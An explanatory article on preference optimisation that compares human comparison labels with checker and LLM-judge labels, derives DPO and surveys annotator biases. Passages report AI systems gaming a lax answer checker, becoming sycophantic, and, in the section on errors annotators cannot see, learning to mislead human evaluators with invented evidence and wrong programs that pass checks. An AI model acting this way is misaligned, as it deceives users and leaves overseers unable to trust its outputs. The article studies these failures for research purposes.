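# Automatically Generated Preference Pairs and Human Comparison Labels: How Their Biases Differ in Preference Optimisation

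## What a preference pair is and where its label comes from

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that usually comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. It uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for which is better. The better response is called *chosen* and the other *rejected*. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

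At first the labels came from people. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to most of what users ask a chatbot, but a person who reads two answers can usually say which is better. Programs now do much of this work. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the popular datasets for this kind of training now contain labels from language models. The training procedure does not check the labels, so the faults of whoever or whatever produced them pass into the model.

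Where a program can score answers, a developer could also skip the pairs and train on the scores with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers and each update favours those that scored well. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) says pairs remain in use because they take less compute than learning from freshly sampled answers, work in domains without a checker, and leave a better starting point for reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning alone. On the last of these reasons, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a benchmark average of 74.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model that had preference training before reinforcement learning and 71.9 for one that had not (one run each). However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning,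 describes teams that often skip preference training for tasks with a checkable answer.

### One question, eight answers

Suppose a developer gives a model this prompt: "A bag holds three red balls and two blue ones. Someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. What is the probability that both are red?" The right answer is 3/10. The developer samples eight complete responses, or *rollouts*. A small program, the *checker*, compares the text of each final answer with the key, "3/10".

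| Response | Working | Final answer | Matches key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/5 × 2/4, in one line | 3/10 | yes |
| B | the same, under headings, with a long recap | 3/10 | yes |
| C | 3/5 × 2/4 | 30 per cent | no |
| D | "three red balls, ten possible pairs" | 3/10 | yes |
| E | 3/5 × 3/5, as if the first ball went back | 9/25 | no |
| F | 3/5 × 2/5, forgetting that one ball has left the bag | 6/25 | no |
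| G | stops after the first draw | 3/5 | no |
| H | 3/5 × 2/4, then adds tops and bottoms | 5/9 | no |

Response D reaches the correct answer by luck. Three of the ten possible pairs are all red, but its reasoning counts red balls instead of red pairs, and the two counts would differ if there were four red balls.

A person who compares A with E picks A. If she compares A with B, both are correct but she still has to pick one, so her choice reflects length or layout. If she compares E with G, she may well favour E because it at least attempts the second draw. Lambert stresses that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative, and that models can learn from pairs where both responses are wrong.

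The checker has no such freedom. It accepts A, B and D and rejects the other five, and the developer can pair each accepted response with each rejected one, which gives fifteen pairs. Eight of them, A or B over E, F, G or H, teach what the developer intended. Six are *tied pairs*: A over C and B over C rank one right response above another, and D over E, F, G or H ranks one piece of bad reasoning above another. The last, D over C, is a *flipped pair*, since the chosen response is the worse of the two. (Someone who cares only about final answers would count D as right, and would then find twelve sound pairs and three tied ones.) A better checker would avoid some of these tied and flipped pairs. The mathematics checker that *Olmo 3* describes for its reinforcement learning stage normalises the answer and compares it with the reference using SymPy, an algebra library, so it can treat 6/20 and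 3/10 as the same answer. It would still accept D, because it checks only the final answer and not the reasoning.

A search builds each pair from two possible next steps in a response. Suppose a response so far reads "The first ball is red with probability 3/5." Two *search branches* continue it: "Two of the four remaining balls are red, so multiply by 2/4" and "The second ball has the same chance, so multiply by 3/5". From each branch the program samples, for example, eight complete continuations and counts how many reach the answer in the key. If seven do from the first branch and one does from the second, the branches get *Monte Carlo values* of 7/8 and 1/8. The step with the higher value, here the correct one, becomes the chosen one, with the prompt and the shared opening as context. Lambert mentions the same use of rollouts from an intermediate state as a source of labels for process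 reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning. These labels still depend on the key, so any mistakes the checker makes affect them, and the small number of samples adds random error.

The *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the responses and scores or compares them, falls between the person and the checker. It can assess clarity or tone as a person does, and it needs no answer key. It also costs less than a person. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and that of a frontier model's verdict at less than a cent. But the judge has its own biases. Curci and colleagues list studies in which length, formatting, and similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the response all influenced the verdict.

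Some developers label pairs without having a person or a model read the responses. For the pairs used to train *Olmo 3*'s reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote every chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response, so the label records only which model wrote each response. This method is called *delta learning*, after the idea that the quality gap between the two responses (the delta) matters more than the quality of either.

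### From a label to a loss

A label only records who won. To learn from it, developers assume a rule for how wins come about, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $\succ$ means "wins against", and $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for the quality of response $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each response an even chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent.

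The Bradley–Terry model suits human labels fairly well, because how often people disagree gives some information about how close two responses are. A checker puts A above E every time, which corresponds to an infinite gap between their scores in the model, and this affects the margin at which training settles.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits $r$ to the labels as a separate reward model. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They began from a known result about the best model $\pi^*$ under that penalised objective:

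$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In this formula $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can solve the equation for the score, which comes out as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, and put that into Bradley–Terry. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms are equal and cancel. What is left contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, what remains of a response's score is its *implicit reward*, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of trained to reference probability:

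$$h(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The negative log-likelihood of the labels then becomes the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_c) - h(y_r)\big)\big]$$

The responses $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it, and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The difference $h(y_c) - h(y_r)$ is the *implicit margin*. (Some versions, including the one that Curci and colleagues use, divide each log-ratio by the length of the response to weaken the pull towards long answers.)

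Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ for the pair A over E, and that the reference model gives A a log-probability of −12 and E one of −11, so it slightly favours the wrong answer. Before training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If after some training steps the trained model gives A −10 and E −14, the implicit rewards are $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and $0.1 \times (-3) = -0.3$. The margin is then 0.5, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, about 0.474.

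The loss would be the same if A had *fallen* to −13 and E to −17, because it depends only on the margin. Lambert says that in practice both responses tend to become less likely, with the rejected one falling further.

The label also affects how strongly each pair influences training. The gradient for a pair is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.378 in the example. If the label had wrongly named E as the chosen response, the same model would have a margin of −0.5, a loss of 0.974 and a weight of 0.622. The weight comes from differentiating the loss, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that it concentrates training on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. When they tried a naive version without the weight, the model could degenerate. "Wrongly" here means contrary to the label, so if a model already ranks A above E, a false label gives the pair more weight than a true one.

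### On-policy and off-policy pairs

The eight responses came from the model that the developer wants to train. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses the term *on-policy* for pairs like these, whose responses come from the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Pairs whose responses come from other models are *off-policy*. People often use *on-policy* more loosely. According to Lambert, they also call a dataset on-policy if its responses come from the same family of models, or if the trained model contributed some responses to a larger pool.

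DPO shifts probability between responses already in the dataset, without sampling new ones during training. If the model would hardly ever write either response in a pair, it is hard to say how the shift affects the responses it would write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) gives this out-of-distribution problem as the reason for on-policy sampling. A pair can also become less useful as training continues. After enough training on A over E, the model may no longer treat the first ball as if it went back into the bag, and more pairs correcting that mistake would then add little.

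It is less clear how much preference tuning suffers when the responses come from another model. *CroCo* (2026), a study of cross-lingual preference tuning, ran its pipeline on EuroLLM-9B twice, once with the model's own responses and once with a different model's. The model's own responses won in 10 of 14 settings, while the other model's gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often nothing. *Olmo 3* reports a better result for such off-policy pairs. Neither response in its Qwen pairs came from the trained model, yet DPO on them raised a development checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas training it to imitate the same chosen responses lowered the score to 64.5. The two Qwen models scored 83.2 and 35.1 on the same benchmarks. Perhaps off-policy pairs need a gap like that to be worth much, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.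 Off-policy pairs can at least be reused on other models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the Qwen pairs on an unrelated model, where DPO at first lowered benchmark accuracy but preserved reasoning after the developers switched off a mechanism that balances load between parts of the network.

The source of the label matters here because newly sampled responses need new labels. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* lists repeated calls to a human or automatic judge among the main drawbacks of sampling during training. It describes a compromise in which the developer samples one batch from the model beforehand and mixes it with off-policy data. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on a research agent, reports a purely offline version. Its developers sampled several attempts per task from the fine-tuned model and scored them, which produced about 21,000 pairs without further interaction.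 With an automatic checker, labelling takes almost no compute and sampling takes most of it. In the reinforcement learning run for the 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model, generating responses took about five times as much compute as training on them.

### Random error, systematic bias and exploitable error

"Noisy labels" can mean at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

- Random error: a tired labeller means to click on A and clicks on E.
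- Systematic bias: a judge prefers B to A, and every answer with headings to every plain one.
- Exploitable error: a lax checker accepts any response that contains "3/10" somewhere, and the model learns to finish with a list of twenty likely fractions.

Random labelling errors do not depend on the content of the responses. They partly cancel over many pairs, so as long as most labels are right, the labels still push the model in the right direction, though more weakly, and more data helps to offset the errors.

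More data does not help against a systematic bias. Curci and colleagues show this for pairs in which one fixed model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. Let $f$ be a *spurious feature*, something like bold type that should have no bearing on the label, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of responses from the two models that have it. If the models write independently of each other, someone who sees only the feature, and guesses when both or neither response has it, can name the chosen response with accuracy

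$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If bold type appears in 90 per cent of one model's responses and 30 per cent of the other's, the figure is 80 per cent, however many pairs there are. In their own data, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the longer response in about 82 per cent of its pairs with the 0.6-billion one. In a dataset of responses from many models, labelled by an LLM judge, the preferred response was longer in 55 per cent of pairs. DPO also gave worse results on pairs from two fixed models than on the judged dataset. They did not alter the features directly, so it is a plausible inference, not a tested result, that style caused the worse results. When a checker scores eight responses from a single model, there is no difference between models to bias the pairs. Any bias must then come from which responses pass, as happens when the answer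 key doesn't include answers written as percentages and the checker rejects them all.

A bias of this kind can appear in behaviour that nobody was labelling. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and remained elevated through reinforcement learning. Training only on the delta-learning pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs from a GPT judge.

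Exploitable errors are false positives (wrong responses that the checker accepts), but few false positives are exploitable. The checker accepted D because of a coincidence that will not repeat on the next prompt. The list of fractions works on nearly every prompt whose answer is a simple fraction, so a model that alternates between sampling and training can produce it more and more often, and the checker's error rate rises even though the checker hasn't changed. The common term *reward hacking* does not quite describe this, because Curci and colleagues use it whenever the implicit margin grows without better benchmark results, which includes cases where a model has only learned a bias from a fixed dataset.

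Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is the reverse. This is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and people have biases too. The rule fits the example well enough, since the labeller might choose differently tomorrow, while the checker will always reject C. But it doesn't account for exploitable errors. A checker with a single flaw can look almost free of noise and bias on ordinary responses, and the flaw starts to matter only when the model finds it.

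## Collecting human comparisons and the biases they carry

According to Lambert's rule of thumb, human labels are noisy but have little bias. Measurements of how often people agree support the first claim. The second is less well supported, because researchers have documented several biases that annotators (the people who give the labels) share. The strength of these biases seems to depend partly on how a developer collects the comparisons.

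### Instructions, scales and ties

A developer can hire annotators directly or buy comparisons from a vendor. Lambert describes a typical contract as about six weeks of weekly batches, with more of the early batches discarded for poor quality. The buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, often a long document of priorities and corner cases. Vague instructions add noise, and *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, warns that they can also lead annotators to judge a slightly different task from the one the developer intended. An annotator told to pick the "more helpful" answer to the question about the red balls may well prefer B, with its headings and recap, while one told to pick the cleaner derivation may prefer A.

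Annotators usually see two responses side by side and mark their preference on a scale. On a five-point scale, the middle point is a tie. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle point and so forces a choice. Lambert notes that, with either kind of scale, developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before training, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label.

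If annotators can declare ties, they don't have to invent a preference, but some use the option much more than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, one annotator never declared a tie and another declared one in 25.7 per cent of comparisons. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus, which the study takes as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality.

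The same study shows why developers ask for comparisons rather than a score per item. When its experts rated items one at a time, the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 per cent for one expert to 81 per cent for another. A comparison removes that difference between harsh and lenient raters. The experts' rankings correlated with the consensus at 0.777 to 0.923 when they compared pairs and at 0.714 to 0.870 when they gave ratings.

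### Agreement and close calls

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts gave the same label 71.4 per cent of the time. Random labels would agree 50 per cent of the time, so the experts' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was (0.714 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.43. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

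All three experts agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. The others presumably split two to one, so a single expert would have given the minority verdict on about a third of them. Taking the majority verdict of three annotators instead of relying on one would therefore change about 14 per cent of all labels.

People also sometimes change their preference when they repeat a comparison. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent. Of the 29 comparisons they had first answered with "slightly better", they preferred the same response in only 17, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers excluded slight preferences from the data they used to test models.

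Disagreement gathers on close calls between systems too. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports low agreement across six question-answering systems, several of them similar in quality, and substantially higher agreement when the comparison covers only a strong, a middling and a weak one. (Its figures also depend on how one counts ties, so agreement rates from different studies do not compare directly.)

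If people split on close pairs and agree on lopsided ones, a vote among several people measures how far apart the two responses are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in scores is the logarithm of the odds, so a vote of nine to one implies a gap of log 9, about 2.2, and a vote of six to four implies a gap of about 0.4. Three voters can only split 3:0 or 2:1, so they measure the gap only coarsely. A single vote cannot measure the gap for its own pair, although the share of wins across many similar pairs still gives some information.

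An even vote can mean that annotators have no strong preference, or that two groups have strong but opposing ones. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as equal quality. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by frontier models with and without reasoning, and found a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.070, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators did not seem to be guessing. One favoured the reasoning models' stories 70 to 80 per cent of the time on most criteria, while another chose them overall in only 36.7 per cent of cases. The paper's analysis suggests that annotators gave the criteria different weights.

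Annotators can all agree and still be wrong, as *Bridging the Gap* points out. If they share a bias, collecting more votes or more pairs does not remove it.

### Length, layout and openings

Annotators often prefer the longer response even when the content is the same, according to earlier evidence cited in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026). *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) cites a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study attributed this preference to a wordy, chatty style.

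Longer answers often do contain more, so it is hard to say how much of this is bias. To separate length from content, Kim and colleagues pad or trim a response, use a classifier to check that its meaning is unchanged, and see whether the preference flips. If it flips in more than half of the comparisons with rewritten versions, they count the original preference as length-biased. For example, suppose a reward model (the learned scorer from the older recipe) ranks B above A, and someone writes four versions of B without the recap. If A beats three of them, B probably won the original comparison because of the recap. They ran this test on reward models, not annotators, so it measures the bias in the labels together with any bias that training added. Retraining on corrected pairs reduced the bias and led to more concise answers.

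Lambert classes formatting habits, like length, as biases that annotators pass on although nobody asked for them, but that developers can detect and mitigate more easily than sycophancy. Repeated rounds of training can amplify these habits. He also lists *prefix bias*, where the opening of a response influences the verdict too much.

An experiment by Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, fits with that. They cut off the ends of both responses in each pair and trained reward models on the rest. With one dataset of 80,000 pairs, a reward model trained on full responses scored 75.85 per cent on RewardBench, a test of reward models. A model trained on the first 40 per cent of each response scored 76.35 per cent, and one trained on the first quarter scored 69.92 per cent. With another dataset, keeping only the first half raised the score from 65.96 to 72.16 per cent.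 This is weak evidence about people, because such datasets also include automatic labels. Giving the opening more weight may also be justified, since a reader can reject a response that starts with the wrong answer without reading the rest.

### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues first asked what an overall quality score covers. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each response had any of ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by their own standards. A regression of the ratings on the errors gave refusals the largest weight, and gave much less to factual errors and statements that contradicted the prompt. Annotators also agreed least about factual errors (0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals), probably because checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal.

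Their second experiment varied tone. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either cautiously or with authority, which produced 1,500 responses for crowdworkers to judge. The researchers marked 300 examples for each kind of error as a reference. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the response was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer (cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims). Rated assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, though good answers might sound more assured. The researchers knew the hypothesis when they labelled the reference examples, which is a weakness, but the design separates tone from accuracy better than most.

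Early evidence suggests that this bias reaches trained models. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained without it. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot establish that the reinforcement learning caused the difference.

### Agreement with the user

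*Sycophancy* is the tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human label for 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, though no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

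They then wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and had five crowdworkers compare each pair of answers, one persuasively endorsing the misconception and the other correcting it. The crowdworkers mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so this part of the study tests whether people can resist a good argument for something false rather than whether they like flattery.

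The 2023 result led many people to blame human labels for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the question by separating agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. The earlier analysis had not made this distinction, which matters because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, and its verdicts matched human ones about 92 per cent of the time on validation samples. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

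| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Most of these gaps are small. The more agreeable response won about 59 per cent of the untied pairs in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is also stronger where the user is right. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its voters favoured validation most where the user's moral claim was wrong.

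Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the collection method explains the differences between the datasets. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from real users, HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and models. It bears on whether the person who writes the prompt should also label the responses, a question that Lambert credits to the researcher John Schulman. Users may be worse than others at noticing that a model is flattering them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

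Automatic labels can have the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on scores from an LLM judge whose grading criteria were built around values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised those values than when they de-emphasised them. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often.

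### Errors that annotators cannot see

The biases described so far affect choices between responses that annotators can in principle assess. Annotators can't detect some errors, at least in the time they have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model is trained against such judges. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check each one.

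For the question-answering task, the researchers trained a reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena and optimised the language model against it. Evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. With a second reward model, built from human judgements of similar arguments, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, above the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random between the two options.

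According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. These would be called exploitable errors in a checker, but here the model exploits a person.

The programming task complicates the contrast between people and checkers. Wen and colleagues found in a pilot that evaluators typically tried two or three simple tests per program, so they imitated this in the training reward with a checker that ran only the two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two humans' verdicts. After training, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. Training against a weak checker had produced more wrong programs that passed people's similar checks. Evaluators with more time might have caught many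 of these errors, and both models were small and from 2023. But better models also write longer and harder answers, without a matching increase in the time annotators have to check them.

### What a ranking leaves out

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even an annotator who had none of these faults and always picked the better response could produce labels that lead to a bad model, because a comparison records which response is better but not by how much.

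In this account, a pretrained model is a set of strategies plus a rule that sends each query to one of them. Later training can change the rule but cannot add strategies. In the opening example, the model is too crude to tell three queries apart, so it has to use one strategy for all three. The numbers in the table are chosen to satisfy the example's conditions, and the names are only there to make it concrete.

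| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shortcut | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shortcut | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Double-checking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Comparing three strategies in pairs gives three comparisons per query, or nine across the three queries. Counting wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Earlier work cited by Zhao and colleagues shows that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback amounts to the same rule. The rule selects the first shortcut even though double-checking is worth more, because double-checking loses narrowly on the first two queries and its larger win over the first shortcut on the third counts as only one win.

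A better algorithm would not fix this. If the 0.5 were 0.1, double-checking would total 1.9 and the first shortcut would actually be the best choice, but all nine comparisons would come out the same. So no algorithm that uses only the comparisons can pick the best strategy in both cases.

The general theorem covers every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns from comparisons, even with unlimited labels, no noise, and freshly sampled responses. For each combination there is some objective $u$ for which

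$$\max_{M^*} \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[u(q, M^*(q))]}{\mathbb{E}_q[u(q, M(q))]} \;\geq\; \Omega\big(\sqrt{|S|}\big)$$

$M$ is the model the algorithm produces, $M^*$ ranges over the models training could have produced from the same starting point, $u(q, M(q))$ is the value of a model's response to query $q$, and $|S|$ is the number of strategies. $\Omega$ means "at least, up to a constant factor". Quadrupling the number of strategies doubles the bound. The theorem assumes far more possible queries than strategies or internal representations.

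In the proof, Zhao and colleagues choose the values last. They first divide the queries into groups that the model can hardly tell apart, and give each group a different favourite strategy. This fixes every comparison, and therefore what the algorithm learns. If the trained model seldom uses a group's favourite, they make that favourite worth far more to the group than any other strategy, and leave the other groups almost indifferent. The comparisons stay the same, but the model serves the wrong queries. This is a worst case, and the problem may be much less severe for real objectives.

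Split votes can partly solve this problem. If annotators follow the exponential form of Bradley–Terry that DPO assumes, a learner can infer the gap in value between two responses from how often annotators disagree, and earlier work found that it can then reach the best policy. But if a response with value $u_1$ instead beats one with value $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to $|S|$, in a setting where some queries may also be worth more than others. Developers mostly cannot verify which form, if either, their annotators follow, and the story comparisons above suggest that some disagreement is unrelated to how close the responses are in value.

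A more dependable remedy is to collect some magnitudes. Zhao and colleagues cite a result that numerical judgements, in a number proportional to $\log^2 |S|$, are enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. Annotators could flag especially poor responses, or state how much better the winner is, as the five-point scale already lets them do. Another suggestion is that annotators declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. That suits tasks where success is close to all-or-nothing, but in the aesthetic study the annotators who declared the most ties were the furthest from the consensus.

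Zhao and colleagues think that backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck its work, is a real example of the double-checking strategy. In a sample of responses by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, most of the backtracking corrected no error. They argue that a model cannot predict when it will need to recheck, so it has to do so often or not at all. To test how backtracking affects comparisons, they took 50 questions from each of the benchmarks MATH and LiveBench, sampled ten responses per question, and paired a correct response that backtracked with a correct one that did not. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator.

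On MATH, the language-model annotator chose the response without backtracking 78 per cent of the time under detailed instructions and 94 per cent when simply asked for the better solution. On LiveBench the figures were 52 per cent (against 41 for backtracking) and 70 per cent, and with at most 50 pairs the first of these could be chance. The backtracking responses in this test were the longest available. When the researchers used the shortest of each kind, the preference remained, at 72 and 78 per cent on MATH and 56 and 70 per cent on LiveBench, although even these pairs need not have matched in length. Because the annotator was always a language model, it is unclear how strongly people share this preference. A plausible explanation for it is that when both answers are correct, rechecking makes a response longer without any benefit the annotator can see. Rechecking helps on other questions,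 which the responding model would otherwise have got wrong.

The theorem applies to any label that records only an order, whether a person makes the comparison or a program derives it from a number. Two search branches with Monte Carlo values of 7/8 and 1/8 produce the same label as two with values of 5/8 and 4/8, and an LLM judge's scores of 9 and 3 produce the same label as scores of 9 and 8. Losses that tolerate wrong labels do not recover the size of the difference, because these labels can all be correct.

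Pass/fail scores are an exception. If only correctness matters, every untied pair has the same gap, so keeping only the order loses no information. For example, if every value above zero in the table above stands for a correct answer, double-checking passes on all three queries and never loses a comparison, and the Borda count selects it. Graded scores do lose information, but the developer knows the size of the gap before turning it into a label and can store it with the pair.

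## Scoring sampled answers with a checker

Turning pass/fail scores into pairs loses no information about correctness if the scores are right, but checkers get some wrong. Each pair combines a response the checker accepted with one it rejected, so a small error rate in the scores can become a large one in the pairs.

### Thirty samples and ten pairs per problem

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) described a procedure that is a good example because it is so simple. They started with Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. They then ran four rounds of the following steps.

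1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each problem, in a fixed format that makes the final answer easy to extract.
2. A program compares each final answer with the one in the dataset. An exact match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
3. The program pairs matching solutions with non-matching ones, ten pairs per problem, and starts again at the top of a list when it runs out. Problems without any wrong solution drop out.
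4. The model trains on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The trained model then becomes the starting point and the reference model for the next round.

The model fails some problems in all 30 attempts, so Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution to the list of correct ones. On those problems, the human solution is the chosen response in every pair, so the label reflects whether a person or the model wrote the response, in addition to whether it is correct.

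The loss adds a likelihood term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_c) - h(y_r)\big) - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens, and $\alpha$, which Pang and colleagues set to 1, weights the new term. The DPO part still depends only on the margin, but the new term gets smaller as the chosen response becomes more probable. If response A is 20 tokens long, the term adds 0.50 to the loss at a log-probability of −10 and 0.65 at −13.

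Accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 55.6 per cent to 73.1, 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6 per cent over four rounds. Plain DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8 per cent and made the chosen solutions less likely as it trained, whereas adding the likelihood term made them more likely. Training the model only to imitate the chosen solutions gave 65.2 per cent, perhaps because this raised the probability of the rejected solutions too. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8 per cent, less than the 78.0 per cent after two rounds, so fresh samples helped more than extra pairs from the old ones.

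These figures are dated. Llama 2 is long out of date, and GPT-4 already scored 92.0 per cent on GSM8K when the paper came out. The test also used exact matching, so part of the gain may come from stating answers in the required format. Exact matching suits GSM8K because the answers are plain numbers. Harder mathematics and programming need more complex checkers, which make more varied mistakes.

### Answer matchers mostly refuse right answers

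*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular rule-based mathematics checkers on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99 per cent of the answers they accepted were right. But on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset, they accepted as few as 78 per cent of the right answers. According to the paper, checkers will probably miss more right answers as models improve, because the questions that only strong models can solve tend to have answers that simple rules misjudge.

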